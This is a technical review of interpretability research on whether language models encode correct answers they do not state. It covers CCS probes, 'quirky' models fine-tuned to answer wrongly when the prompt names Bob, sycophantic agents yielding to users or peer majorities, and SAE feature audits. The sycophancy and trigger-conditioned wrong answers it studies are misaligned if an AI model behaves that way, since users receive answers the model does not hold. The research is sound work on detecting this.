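This probe has the lowest possible loss, but its output depends only on whether the number of words is even. A second theorem uses a slightly corrected version of the loss. It shows that, for any CCS probe and any other way of sorting the questions, there is a probe with the same loss that sorts them that way.

The theorems do not show that a linear probe can express such properties or that training would find them. A linear probe for h would have to give the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question opposite scores although h is the same for both, so the model would have to encode an unusual signal, the combination of h and the final word. Farquhar and colleagues showed that this can happen. They asked Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes'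 accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, while many of them detected the added word perfectly.

Another experiment is closer to social pressure. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review. The researchers had chosen that opinion at random. CCS now predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a plot of the activations, the reviews still formed positive and negative groups, but within larger groups defined by Alice's opinion. The activations therefore still contained the answer, but nothing in CCS favoured it over the opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which proposes a different normalisation, attributes this weakness to the fact that the original normalisation removes the most prominent difference within the contrast pairs, but the next most prominent difference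 need not be knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same trouble telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Checking for logical consistency does not separate the two, because a well-simulated character, such as a chemist, is consistent too.

### Models trained to answer as Alice or Bob

One way to test for a hidden answer is to train a model to give wrong answers on cue. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. These models answered correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a specific wrong rule if it contained "Bob". For example, when the question was whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob's rule was to answer yes if the city is in the eastern hemisphere.

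The researchers trained linear probes on Alice prompts only, where the correct answer and the output are the same, and tested them on Bob prompts, where the two differ. They measured the result as

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice prompts, and the floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob prompts. In the middle layers, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. It still recovered 75% when the Bob questions were harder than any in its training data. In later layers, some probes predicted the model's output rather than the correct answer.

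What the probes learned from their labels does not easily explain this result, because some of the tasks were arithmetic, and a linear probe cannot add two numbers unless the model has already done most of the computation. In the addition task, a model has to compute the correct answer to give Bob's, since Bob's rule was to raise the first digit of the correct sum by one. But it does not have to do so for the hemisphere question, where Bob's answer does not depend on latitude, and a standard probe still recovered 90% of the gap on hard questions there.

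The other explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the activations may contain Alice's answer as an alternative to Bob's, because fine-tuning taught each model two answers to the same kind of question. The reverse experiment fits this explanation. Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob prompts also failed to match the output when applied to Alice prompts, which suggests that the activations still contain the wrong answer when the model gives the correct one. If both answers are present whichever name is in the prompt, neither is obviously the one the model holds.

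CCS did worse when its training data covered both names. It recovered 54% of the gap on hard Bob questions when trained on easy Alice prompts, but only 15% when trained on all prompts. This is discouraging for the search for an agreed answer, which would naturally involve training across conditions.

### A test with negated statements

A revision of CCS published at the AAAI conference in 2026 adds a stricter check. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, pair each statement with an opposing one and add "Yes" and "No" to both. A CCS probe then gives four probabilities: p⁺ and p⁻ for the statement, and q⁺ and q⁻ for its opposite. Agreeing with a statement should amount to rejecting its opposite, so p⁺ should be close to q⁻, and p⁻ to q⁺. Two measures express this:

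polar consistency = ½ [(p⁺ − q⁻)² + (p⁻ − q⁺)²] × sign(p⁺ − q⁺) × sign(q⁻ − p⁻)

contradiction index = p⁺q⁺ + p⁻q⁻

Polar consistency and the contradiction index are both low for a coherent probe. For example, if p⁺ = 0.92, p⁻ = 0.08, q⁺ = 0.11 and q⁻ = 0.89, polar consistency is about 0.001 and the contradiction index is 0.17. A negative polar consistency means the probe prefers one statement when the texts end in "Yes" and the other when they end in "No".

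Sadiekh and colleagues applied the measures to 16 models, using datasets that each contained over 600 pairs of harmful and harmless statements. In some datasets, the paired statements differed only by the word "not", while in others they were also reworded. In the larger models, the two kinds of dataset gave similar results, with average differences of 0.03 in polar consistency and 0.07 in the contradiction index. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" shifted the measures by 0.27 and 0.32, so the probes were sensitive to the meaning of the negation. These comparisons included only layers where the probe correctly classified statements as harmful or harmless at least 62.5% of the time.

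The check rules out some of the features that CCS wrongly accepted. If both statements in a pair end in "Banana", a probe for that word gives p⁺ = q⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = q⁻ = 0, and the contradiction index is 1. But any property that reverses under negation still passes. With p⁺ = q⁻ = h and p⁻ = q⁺ = 1 − h, both measures are zero when h is 0 or 1. Social acceptability is such a property, and it is a plausible interpretation of a direction that separates harmful from harmless statements. Alice's opinion is another, because if she thinks silicon is mostly an oxide, she also rejects the statement that it is not. The revised method therefore cannot distinguish a model's answer from a reported one. Sadiekh and colleagues also did not apply it to multiple-choice questions.

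### The gap between knowledge and prediction

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) make the largest claims about unused knowledge on multiple-choice questions, in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They trained two linear probes on the same activation at the last token of the prompt. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. Each probe has one weight vector per option. These vectors span a small subspace of the activation space, and the probe's scores for the options serve as coordinates in that subspace.

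On some benchmarks the knowledge probe was far more accurate than the model. Park and colleagues then tried to close this gap with an intervention called KAPPA, which makes the smallest change to the activation r that gives the prediction probe the same scores as the knowledge probe:

r′ = r + W (WᵀW)⁻¹ (s_know − s_pred)

The columns of W are the prediction probe's weight vectors, and s_know and s_pred are the scores from the knowledge and prediction probes. If the prediction probe scores oxide 1 and sulfide 3, while the knowledge probe scores them 2 and 0.5, the prediction probe's scores on the new activation will be 2 and 0.5. The part of the activation outside the prediction subspace stays the same. The table shows accuracies in percent for two instruction-tuned models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The KAPPA results are for the best of three versions, which changed one, three or six layers.

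| Benchmark | Model | Model's own choice | Knowledge probe | Model with KAPPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 58.8 | 80.1 | 64.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama | 56.7 | 76.3 | 73.5 |
| BBQ, questions about age | Qwen | 83.2 | 92.5 | 85.5 |
| BBQ, questions about age | Llama | 59.9 | 89.1 | 76.8 |
| GSM8K with options | Qwen | 47.8 | 50.3 | 49.6 |
| GSM8K with options | Llama | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

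The gap between the probes and the models was large for truthfulness and social bias, moderate for reasoning and almost zero for factual knowledge. On ARC-Challenge and the science part of MMLU, the knowledge probe scored at most 0.2 points higher than the models.

KAPPA's gains show that the prediction subspace influences the output. They are not separate evidence that the model holds the correct answer, because copying answers from the answer key into that subspace should also raise accuracy. The intervention was also stronger than the formula suggests, because the researchers multiplied the knowledge scores by 30 when they changed one layer and by 10 when they changed several.

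The case for unused knowledge thus depends on what the knowledge probe detects, and the probe was trained on labels from the same benchmark as the test questions. Many BBQ questions do not contain enough information for an answer, so the correct option is "undetermined". The model chose this option in 13 to 27% of cases, compared with 38 to 51% for the knowledge probes. A probe can learn from its labels that this option is often correct, even if the model does not tend to prefer it. TruthfulQA may offer a similar shortcut, because its wrong options are popular misconceptions. On benchmarks of plain facts, where such a shortcut is less likely, the gap between the probes and the model nearly disappears.

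The probes' limited transfer between benchmarks also suggests that they partly learned features of the particular dataset. Applying the subspaces from TruthfulQA to the BBQ questions about age raised the agreement between Llama's output and the knowledge probe by 5.7 points, but Park and colleagues conclude that different tasks mostly have different subspaces. A single code for "the answer the model knows" should have transferred better. The model may have lacked the benchmark's convention that "undetermined" is sometimes correct, rather than a way to express its answer. One could test this by stating the convention in the prompt and checking whether the gap between the output and the knowledge probe closes.

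The GSM8K results show that a model can also lack an answer that it would give after writing out its solution. Qwen solved 91.6% of the problems this way, but the knowledge probe found the right option only 50.3% of the time. Most of those answers were not in a form the probe could read until the model had worked them out.

### Agents that yield to a majority

Social pressure is a more natural test than a fine-tuned quirk. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured how much debate reduces the independence of answers from copies of the same model. They estimated the number of independent voters equivalent to three debating copies as 3 / (1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the copies' errors. After twelve rounds, on questions where the copies had initially disagreed, the estimate was 1.02 to 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when the copies reconsidered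 their answers without seeing one another's.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined whether agents that give in still encode their original answers. They first tried to read the original answer letter from the activations. To test this method, they had a coordinator tell each agent which letter to report, regardless of its own answer. The method should still have found the agent's own letter, but it ranked that letter first in none of 1,000 cases. Because the method missed a known disagreement, it could not show whether other agents had changed their minds, so Ni and Zou discarded it.

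The study then examined an unstated premise. To complete "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", a model has to link the church to Spain and Spain to Madrid. Spain is the "bridge" between the two facts. Each agent first completed such a statement alone. Then three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, without mentioning Spain or Italy, and the agent answered again. The study included only statements for which the model could supply both facts, 3 to 9% of the collection, and only agents whose first answer was right.

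Ni and Zou looked for the bridge at the token where the second answer begins, using two ways of translating a middle-layer activation r into words:

logit lens = W_U · norm(r)

Jacobian lens = W_U · norm(J r)

W_U is the unembedding matrix, which the model applies only after the last layer. J is a matrix that estimates how a change at the given layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. Neither lens uses labels for correct answers, so neither can have learned what correct answers look like. The measure was how often the bridge ranked among the top 100 tokens, minus how often an unrelated place did. The table shows the Jacobian lens results for agents that gave in.

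| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Bridge score | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The columns for hidden answers come from a control in which Ni and Zou replaced the agent's first answer with "(answer submitted)". In the main experiment, that answer stayed in the transcript, so the model could have worked backwards from "Madrid" to Spain. With the answer hidden, Ni and Zou still found the bridge in all four models, and they also found it in agents that had not answered before the peers spoke. A model can therefore compute the premise of the correct answer from the question while stating the majority's answer.

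The study shows that the premise survives, but not that the original answer does. An activation can encode Spain without encoding Madrid. To test whether the premise was still usable, Ni and Zou added the bridge's direction to the activations of agents that had given in. This restored the original answer in 41% of cases in the smaller Qwen model and 19% in the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated bridge. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Even in the Qwen models, adding Spain's direction may have made the model derive Madrid again.

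The bridge behind the peers' answer was also readable, with scores of 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the Qwen and Gemma models. So on average, the activations contained premises for both answers. Ni and Zou therefore describe their finding as a represented premise rather than a belief.

The check with the coordinator is evidence against the idea that reading "Sagrada Familia" is enough to make a model represent Spain, whatever answer it gives. Before any pressure, the bridge scores were 0.48 to 0.79. When agents had to state a prescribed answer, the score fell to 0.25 in the smaller Qwen model and to between 0.00 and 0.04 in the others, although the church was still in the prompt. Agents that give in to peers therefore seem to keep working out the question in a way that agents under orders do not. The same check means that a score near zero, like Llama's, does not prove that an agent has abandoned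 its premise.

Hiding the earlier answer also raised the share of questions on which the smaller Qwen model gave in from 8% to 89%. Much of its apparent firmness came from having its earlier answer in the prompt. Batra and colleagues found a related effect in three other models. Labelling a peer's text as the agent's own, without changing the text, shifted the agent's preference towards it by 0.75 to 1.30 logits. An answer may therefore persist across conditions because the transcript contains it, so a study of agreed answers should remove earlier answers from the prompt.

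Batra and colleagues also measured how soon a preference changes. They took agents that changed their answer after reading their peers and made them answer before writing any reasoning. In Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of these forced answers already matched the new answer, compared with 22.3% for agents that changed their answer without seeing any peers. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. In many cases, the model's preference had already changed by the time it finished reading. This makes it less likely that agents usually keep their original choice and suppress it only in what they write, though a trace of the old answer may remain.

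In Ni and Zou's experiment, reading out hidden answers did not improve group decisions after the first round of debate, although it should have if it gave access to better judgements. They let three copies of each model debate freely and counted the candidate answer that the lens ranked highest as each copy's "latent vote". In every model, the most common stated answer was right at least as often as the most common latent vote. In the smaller Qwen, for example, the most common stated answer was right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the most common latent vote.

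### Overridden or erased in late layers

Ni and Zou cite work by Wang and colleagues and by Joswin and colleagues on multiple-choice questions in which a user or an authority endorses a wrong option. In these cases, late layers overrode or erased the correct answer. Ni and Zou also cite Halawi and colleagues, who gave models examples with false labels and found that the correct labels survived in the middle layers until later layers overrode them. The quirky models fit this pattern, since probes for the correct answer worked best in their middle layers.

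If late layers override the correct answer, the middle layers could still contain an agreed answer, in the form of a state that is the same with and without pressure. If the answer is erased, a probe on the late layers cannot find it. Either could explain the failed attempt to read letters. Models tend to form the letter late, so pressure may have changed the choice before the original letter appeared.

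An early trace of the correct answer may also be a provisional answer, computed before information about the user's opinion has reached that position. The persuasion experiments by Sun and colleagues point to this account, since the last token held little trace of any option until an attention head brought in the wrong one. The model had not yet selected the correct option, so there was no earlier choice to override. The correct option's text was still available in the prompt, but that does not mean the model had already chosen it.

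Intervening on a model's activations can show whether it can still give the correct answer after being led to a wrong one. In *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) tested MedGemma-27B on 1,273 medical licensing exam questions, with and without the claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong option. The claim changed the model's answer from the correct one to the suggested wrong one on 135 questions. The researchers averaged the claim's effect on the activations for these questions and subtracted twice that average at a chosen layer. At layer 29 of 62, this restored 21.9% of the lost correct answers, and the model kept 91.2% of its correct answers on questions without the claim. Vectors fitted to groups of similar cases restored 29.2%. Suppressing only the features with the largest differences restored none.

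The intervention recovered the correct answer in a minority of cases, but that answer may not have been present at layer 29. The intervention subtracts the typical effect of the claim about colleagues, which makes the activation more like the one for the original question. The remaining layers could then have produced the answer the model gives without pressure.

### The Hypocrisy Gap

Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, try to measure the distance between what a model encodes as true and what it says under pressure. They pass activations through an SAE and train a sparse linear probe on its features to separate true from false claims in neutral prompts, such as "The correct answer is oxide. Is this claim factually correct?" In the pressured prompt, a user proposes a wrong answer, and the model has to explain briefly whether the user is right before it gives a verdict.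 The Hypocrisy Gap is the difference between two scores from the same probe:

H = T − F

T is the score of the true claim in the neutral prompt, and F is the average score over the tokens the model writes under pressure, both standardised across questions. A high H is meant to show that the model recognises the truth but explains it away.

On a benchmark of sycophancy, H predicted whether the model would side with the user with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.73. A baseline that compared the probabilities of the two verdicts before the explanation scored 0.42 to 0.50. But an AUROC below 0.5 means that a measure predicts the opposite outcome, so reversing it turns a score of 0.24 into 0.76. This changes the comparison:

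| Model | Hypocrisy Gap | F alone, reversed | Verdict probabilities, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

In two of the three models, the explanation score F does better alone than with T, the supposed measure of belief. T alone is close to chance, at 0.49 to 0.58. Most of the gap's success therefore seems to come from the explanation, which the probe scores as less true when the model is about to agree with a mistaken user. This is useful for detecting sycophancy, but it can happen without the model holding a hidden answer.

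In any case, T could not have revealed a hidden answer, because it comes from a prompt without pressure. It measures whether the model recognises the correct answer in that neutral condition, not whether the model still holds that answer after the user has spoken. A more direct test would apply the same probe to each candidate answer inside the pressured prompt, before the explanation begins.

Fine-tuning the SAEs on sycophancy data raised the AUROC to 0.96 for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.94 for a Mistral model. Shiromani and colleagues, who describe these SAEs as specialised diagnostic tools, tuned them on the very contrast between neutral judgements and pressured explanations. The high scores therefore show that an SAE can learn to detect when a model sides with a mistaken user, but not that the model still encodes the correct answer while doing so.

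## The view that answer-predicting sparse features mostly reflect format and uncertainty

A sparse feature can predict whether a model's answer is right without encoding any answer. It may be active when the correct letter is D, or when the model is nearly tied between options, and either property can correlate with errors. On the sceptical view, most features that researchers find by looking for such correlations track the prompt's format or the model's uncertainty. A sparse autoencoder would then provide little evidence of an agreed answer, even if a classifier trained on its features did well.

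The most detailed evidence for this view comes from Nourbakhsh and colleagues' audit of Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. They searched for sparse features that predict errors, discarded those that seemed to depend on format or topic, and edited the rest to see whether the models' answers changed.

### Predicting errors

The questions came from eight datasets on subjects such as common sense, science, medicine and popular misconceptions. Each question appeared in three templates, with labels like "A.", "(A)" or "A:", and in four option orders. The models answered in three ways: with a letter alone, with a letter and then reasons, or with reasons and then a letter. One question could produce 36 prompts per model. The full set had about 1.47 million prompts.

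For every prompt, the researchers recorded the margin and the entropy of the letter probabilities. The margin is negative when the model gives a wrong letter the highest probability. The entropy is high when the probability is spread across several letters, whether or not the most likely letter is correct.

They then ran SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features at two layers of each model. A feature can be active at several tokens, so they kept its highest value in a span of text P:

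A_f = max a_f(t), over all tokens t in P

The main spans were the question, the option block, the prompt's final token and any reasoning the model wrote. If a feature has strengths of 0, 0.2, 0 and 3.1 at the ends of the four options and is inactive elsewhere, its value for the option block is 3.1.

Classifiers trained on these values separated wrong from correct answers on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.715 at the final token, 0.662 for the option block and 0.569 for the question. At the final token, the features explained a median of 28.5% of the variance in entropy but only 11.7% of the variance in the margin. This fits the sceptical view, because predicting the margin, unlike predicting entropy, requires information about which answer is correct.

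On FEVER, a classifier could predict errors without any information about the question's subject. The model decides whether a claim is supported, refuted or impossible to judge, so the options are always the same three verdicts. Features from the text of the correct option predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.910. That text reveals which verdict is correct, and a model that favours one verdict tends to be right when that verdict is correct. The classifier may have learned little more than this pattern. Nourbakhsh and colleagues treat results from this span as a diagnostic because locating it requires the answer key.

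### Four artifact scores

To find features that follow the format, the audit compares a feature's values across versions of the same question. Three of its four scores use eta-squared, the share of a feature's variance that lies between categories:

η² = variance between categories / total variance

Suppose a feature has strength 4 whenever oxide is labeled D and 0 whenever it is labeled A, B or C. The letter then explains all the variance in strength, so η² is 1. If the strength is the same in every order of the options, there is no variance to explain.

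| Score | What it measures | Example of a feature with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Variance explained by the correct letter, with the question and template fixed | Active when D is correct |
| Template | Variance explained by the template, with the question and order fixed | Active on labels in brackets |
| Order | Variance left when the question and template are fixed | Active when the longest option comes first |
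| Text | Strongest link with question category, length, vocabulary or similarity between answers | Active on long chemistry questions |

These scores have different scales, so Nourbakhsh and colleagues convert each one to a percentile among the features they tested in the same setting (the same dataset, model, layer, dictionary, response mode and span). A converted letter score of 0.90 means that the feature depends on the letter more strongly than 90% of those features do. The feature's artifact risk is the highest of its four percentiles, so a high percentile on any one score is enough to make the feature suspect.

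### From 81,304 features to 55

Excluding the spans that need the answer key, the classifiers produced evidence for 81,304 features. To qualify, a feature needed an artifact risk of at most 0.80 in every setting that contributed evidence, and that evidence had to come from at least two datasets. The feature also had to be active on at least 100 prompts in one setting, be active on fewer than 95% of prompts in every setting, and predict errors in a mostly consistent direction. Of the 2,205 features (2.7%) that met all these conditions, the researchers kept the 300 with the strongest evidence.

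They reduced the 300 to 55 with direct logit attribution, which estimates how much a feature pushes the output towards a letter. For feature f, the contribution to the margin is

C_f = A_f × d_f·(u_correct − u_wrong)

where d_f is the feature's direction, and u_correct and u_wrong are the unembedding vectors of the correct letter and the strongest wrong one. If the feature has a strength of 5 and the dot product is 0.3, the formula credits it with 1.5 logits in favour of the correct letter. Without this step, the shortlist could contain features that accompany errors but have no direct effect on the letters.

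To count as favouring the correct letter, a feature had to meet conditions that included a largest contribution of at least 1 logit and the same direction in at least 75% of settings. Features that favour wrong letters had to meet the mirror-image conditions. The researchers also kept some features with large contributions in both directions.

### Editing one feature at a time

The 55 features then went through interventions on test questions that had played no part in the selection. At every token in a span, the researchers changed the residual vector r along the feature's direction:

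r′ = r + (τ − a_f) d_f

Here a_f is the feature's strength at that token and τ is its target strength. They tried five targets: zero, the feature's average, and its current strength plus one, two or four standard deviations. Each test used up to ten prompts on which the feature was especially active. For comparison, they made the same edits to randomly chosen features that were also active on test prompts.

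| Span | Features | Mean absolute change in margin | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Selected | 0.158 | 0.170% | 0.145% |
| Question | Random | 0.135 | 0.013% | 0.119% |
| Options | Selected | 0.216 | 0.209% | 0.172% |
| Options | Random | 0.159 | 0.111% | 0.056% |
| Final token | Selected | 0.154 | 0.159% | 0.723% |
| Final token | Random | 0.237 | 0.347% | 0.462% |

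On the question and option spans together, the selected features changed the margin by 0.187 logits on average, compared with 0.146 for random features. They corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features. The 95% intervals for both differences exclude zero, so the selection found features with more influence than average.

However, the influence is small. If the margin is 2.0, a loss of 0.187 lowers the odds of the correct letter over the most likely wrong letter from about 7.4 to 6.1. The 35 corrections came from only 14 feature-prompt pairs, because several edits of the same feature often corrected the same answer. Edits to the same features also turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones. The average signed change in the margin was close to zero on both spans.

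After Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adjusted the comparison for the size of the edit, the length of the span and other differences between the two groups, the selected features had a detectable advantage only on the option block. Stronger edits had larger effects on average, but the effect grew with every increase in edit strength in only 51.8% of cases, not much more than the 46.6% for random features. When the template or the option order changed, the selected features were not detectably more consistent than random ones in whether they helped or harmed the correct answer.

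At the final token, the answer-predicting features had less effect than random features. The artifact filter may explain this. A model has to convert its choice into a letter at this position, so the most influential features there are likely to depend on the letter, and the filter penalizes features that do.

### Large effects from features that depend on format

A method that doesn't filter for artifacts finds features with much larger effects. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect false statements by Gemma-2-9B. They looked for the layers where the sparse features of false and true answers differ most, and used direct logit attribution to choose 100 features that favour a wrong answer over the correct one. A linear classifier on these features reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.80 on another. With 100 random features from the same layers,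 the scores were 0.76 and 0.68.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted the method to the final token of their multiple-choice prompts. They used their own four layers and did not search for the best ones, so this is not a full replication. The average AUROC was 0.775, compared with 0.761 with random features, so most of the large advantage in the original experiment disappeared.

Editing the adapted method's features changed the margin by 1.760 logits on average, more than ten times as much as editing the audit's selected features at the same token. But it corrected only 0.332% of wrong answers, not detectably more than either comparison group did. Of the 711 features with a non-zero weight in the classifiers, 95.5% were above the artifact threshold in every setting where the method selected them.

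This failure rate is less surprising given that the method selects features that raise one letter's logit relative to another's. When the options are reordered, the correct letter changes, and the features that help the model output that letter should change too. These features do influence the output, but they may act after the model has chosen an option, in which case we can learn little from them about the content of the agreed answer.

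They were also active far more often, on 58% of prompts at the median, compared with about 0.13% for the audit's own features. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Some help regulate the entropy of the output. Others promote or suppress words that start with a particular letter. For one feature, active on 14% of tokens, 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with D. Frequently active features can thus have a clear function, but the sceptical view would predict the functions in these examples.

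The corrections may have been rare partly because the models were seldom close to a tie. A change of 1.76 logits would move the probability of one of two tied letters from 0.50 to 0.85, but would change it by less than 0.002 if the letters were 8 logits apart. The correct letter's probability changed by only about 0.005 on average, which suggests that this letter was far ahead or far behind on most of the edited prompts. A low correction rate alone therefore does not show that a feature has no influence on the choice.

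### Uncertainty and confident errors

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, separated uncertainty from error more directly. They sorted the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to MMLU questions by whether they were correct and whether their entropy was low (confident) or high (uncertain). They identified features linked to error by comparing confident wrong answers with confident correct ones, and features linked to uncertainty by comparing uncertain correct answers with confident correct ones. Some features appeared in both comparisons.

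In Llama, Patel and colleagues suppressed 137 features linked only to error, one at a time, and accuracy fell by an average of only 0.03 percentage points. Suppressing a single uncertainty feature in the last layer lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. That feature may have other functions too, so the drop does not show that the model needs a representation of uncertainty. The group linked only to error also depended heavily on the entropy thresholds. With a split at the median, only 7.5% of Llama's error features stayed in that group.

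Suppressing 55 features linked to both error and uncertainty raised Llama's accuracy on held-out questions from 61.9% to 63.0%, while suppressing a random set of the same size left it unchanged. Entropy fell much more, from 0.824 to 0.205, which suggests that these features mainly affect how confident the model is in its answers.

Three of these features predicted whether Llama's answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.787. The entropy of its letter probabilities, which can be computed without an SAE, had an AUROC of 0.805. Nourbakhsh and colleagues do not compare their classifiers with entropy in this way, so their 0.715 does not show that sparse features contain information about errors that is not already in the output.

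"Uncertainty" only partly describes the errors in the audit. When the models answered with a letter alone, the smaller one was right 43.8% of the time and the larger one 58.6%. The smaller model gave a wrong letter a probability of at least 0.70 in 52.0% of all cases, and the larger one did so in 39.3%. More than nine in ten errors were therefore confident, so features that only detected near-ties would miss most of them.

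Confidence on one prompt doesn't imply an agreed answer either. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) measured how often a model's choice changed with the structure of the prompt. For three older open models, the choice changed on 50 to 56% of questions in Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, but on only 18 to 23% in TruthfulQA. Overall accuracy on Med-HALT hardly changed, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The paper also found that existing methods for detecting false answers mostly detect inconsistency.

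The audit includes questions from both benchmarks. On Med-HALT, the two Gemma models chose the correct option only 6% and 12% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so something must have systematically steered them away from it. If their wrong choices also varied with the prompt, as those of the older models did, the models would be reliably wrong without holding any particular wrong answer. A classifier trained to separate "wrong" from "correct" would put these errors in the same class as firmly held misconceptions.

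### Why sparsity may favour surface cues

The training objective of an SAE could help explain why its features follow format. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse an activation with two parts. One part is a stable cue along a single direction, such as a word that appears in most examples of reasoning. The other is spread over many directions and varies between examples.

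Suppose the cue has a length of 1, and the other part consists of 100 components of 0.1 each in perpendicular directions, so its total length is also 1. If the dictionary contains exactly these directions, minimising the SAE loss shrinks every feature strength by λ/2, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty, and sets any strength below λ/2 to zero. With λ = 0.4, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, but all 100 components of the other part are set to zero. The features then miss half of the activation's squared length, even though the dictionary contains every direction needed to represent it.

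Ma and colleagues selected features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of these features became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words or phrases into text without reasoning. The audit selects features in a similar way, from differences between wrong and correct answers, and cites this work in its conclusion to explain its results.

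A prompt's template can provide such a stable cue. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered 1,000 prompts by adding irrelevant context, changing the format, or making small edits to words and punctuation. In all 27 SAEs they tested, including some for Gemma 3, changes to context and format shifted the features more than small edits did. Features they selected for consistent shifts on some variants moved in the same direction 95% of the time on new ones, compared with 76% for random features.

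The lack of a clean sparse feature for the favoured option would be stronger evidence against an agreed answer stored in a single shared direction than against one spread over many directions. If a model encodes its answer differently for each question, a sparse dictionary could lose the answer while the activation still contains it. But a single direction that marks the favoured option in every question would be as stable as a format cue, so sparsity should help to preserve it.

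### Failure by construction

The artifact threshold removes many features even if none of them is unusual. By definition, one fifth of the tested features exceed the 80th percentile on each score. If the four scores were independent, the share that exceeded it on at least one would be

1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59

So 59% of features would fail in a single setting, no matter how weak their links with format were in absolute terms. A feature must also pass in every setting that contributes evidence, so 83% would fail with two independent settings. Real scores and settings are probably correlated, which would lower these figures, but many features have evidence from more than two settings, which would raise them. The drop from 81,304 features to 2,205 therefore cannot show that 97% of the original features are artifacts. Nourbakhsh and colleagues note that the risk is a relative score, not a probability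 of contamination.

Of the 55 features that finally pass, 26 (47%) still have a tag for a possible artifact or a topic. A feature can receive this tag for having an artifact risk of at least 0.70. If the scores in one setting were independent, 1 − (0.7/0.8)⁴, or 41%, of features with a risk below 0.80 would have a risk that high, which is only slightly less than the 47% in the audit.

The result for the adapted HalluSAE method is harder to dismiss because 98.9% of its selections exceeded the threshold, counting each setting separately, which is far above 59%. But the percentile compares these very active features mostly with rarely active ones. A feature that is active on one prompt in a thousand can correlate only weakly with most properties of the text, so a frequently active feature may rank high partly because it is active more often. Comparing features of similar frequency would separate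 this effect from dependence on format.

### Influences that the audit could miss

Direct logit attribution is a questionable filter for features on the question and option tokens, because earlier tokens affect the answer's logit only through attention heads (*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, 2026). A feature at the end of "oxide" might work by attracting a head that then copies the letter D, even if the feature's own direction does not point towards D. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that applying the unembedding matrix to such indirect contributions produces "illusory" interpretations. Cutting the 300 features to 55 may therefore have discarded some that influence the choice of option.

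Even direct contributions can be misleading. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) points out that later layers sometimes erase what earlier layers wrote. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) removed the components with the largest direct contributions from a small language model. The predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of those contributions.

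The requirement of a stable direction across option orders raises a further problem at the final token. Suppose oxide is D and sulfide is A in one order, and the letters are the other way round in another. If sulfide is the strongest wrong answer and a feature has the same strength A_f in both, its direct contributions to the margin are

A_f d_f·(u_D − u_A) and A_f d_f·(u_A − u_D)

These numbers have opposite signs and a feature's strength can't be negative, so no single feature can directly support oxide in both orders. For direct effects on letters, the artifact filter conflicts with the attribution step, because the filter favours features that keep the same strength when the order changes, while the attribution step favours those that consistently support the correct letter.

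Attention heads can look up the current letter, so a stable effect is possible on the question and option spans, and its absence there is more informative. But the edits were poorly suited to finding a mark on the favoured option. Three of the five raised the feature by the same amount at every token in the block. If a head selects the option with the highest score, as *How LLMs Are Persuaded* describes, raising every score equally does not change which option wins. Setting the feature to zero or to its average could remove the winner's advantage, but the reported averages combine all five edits.

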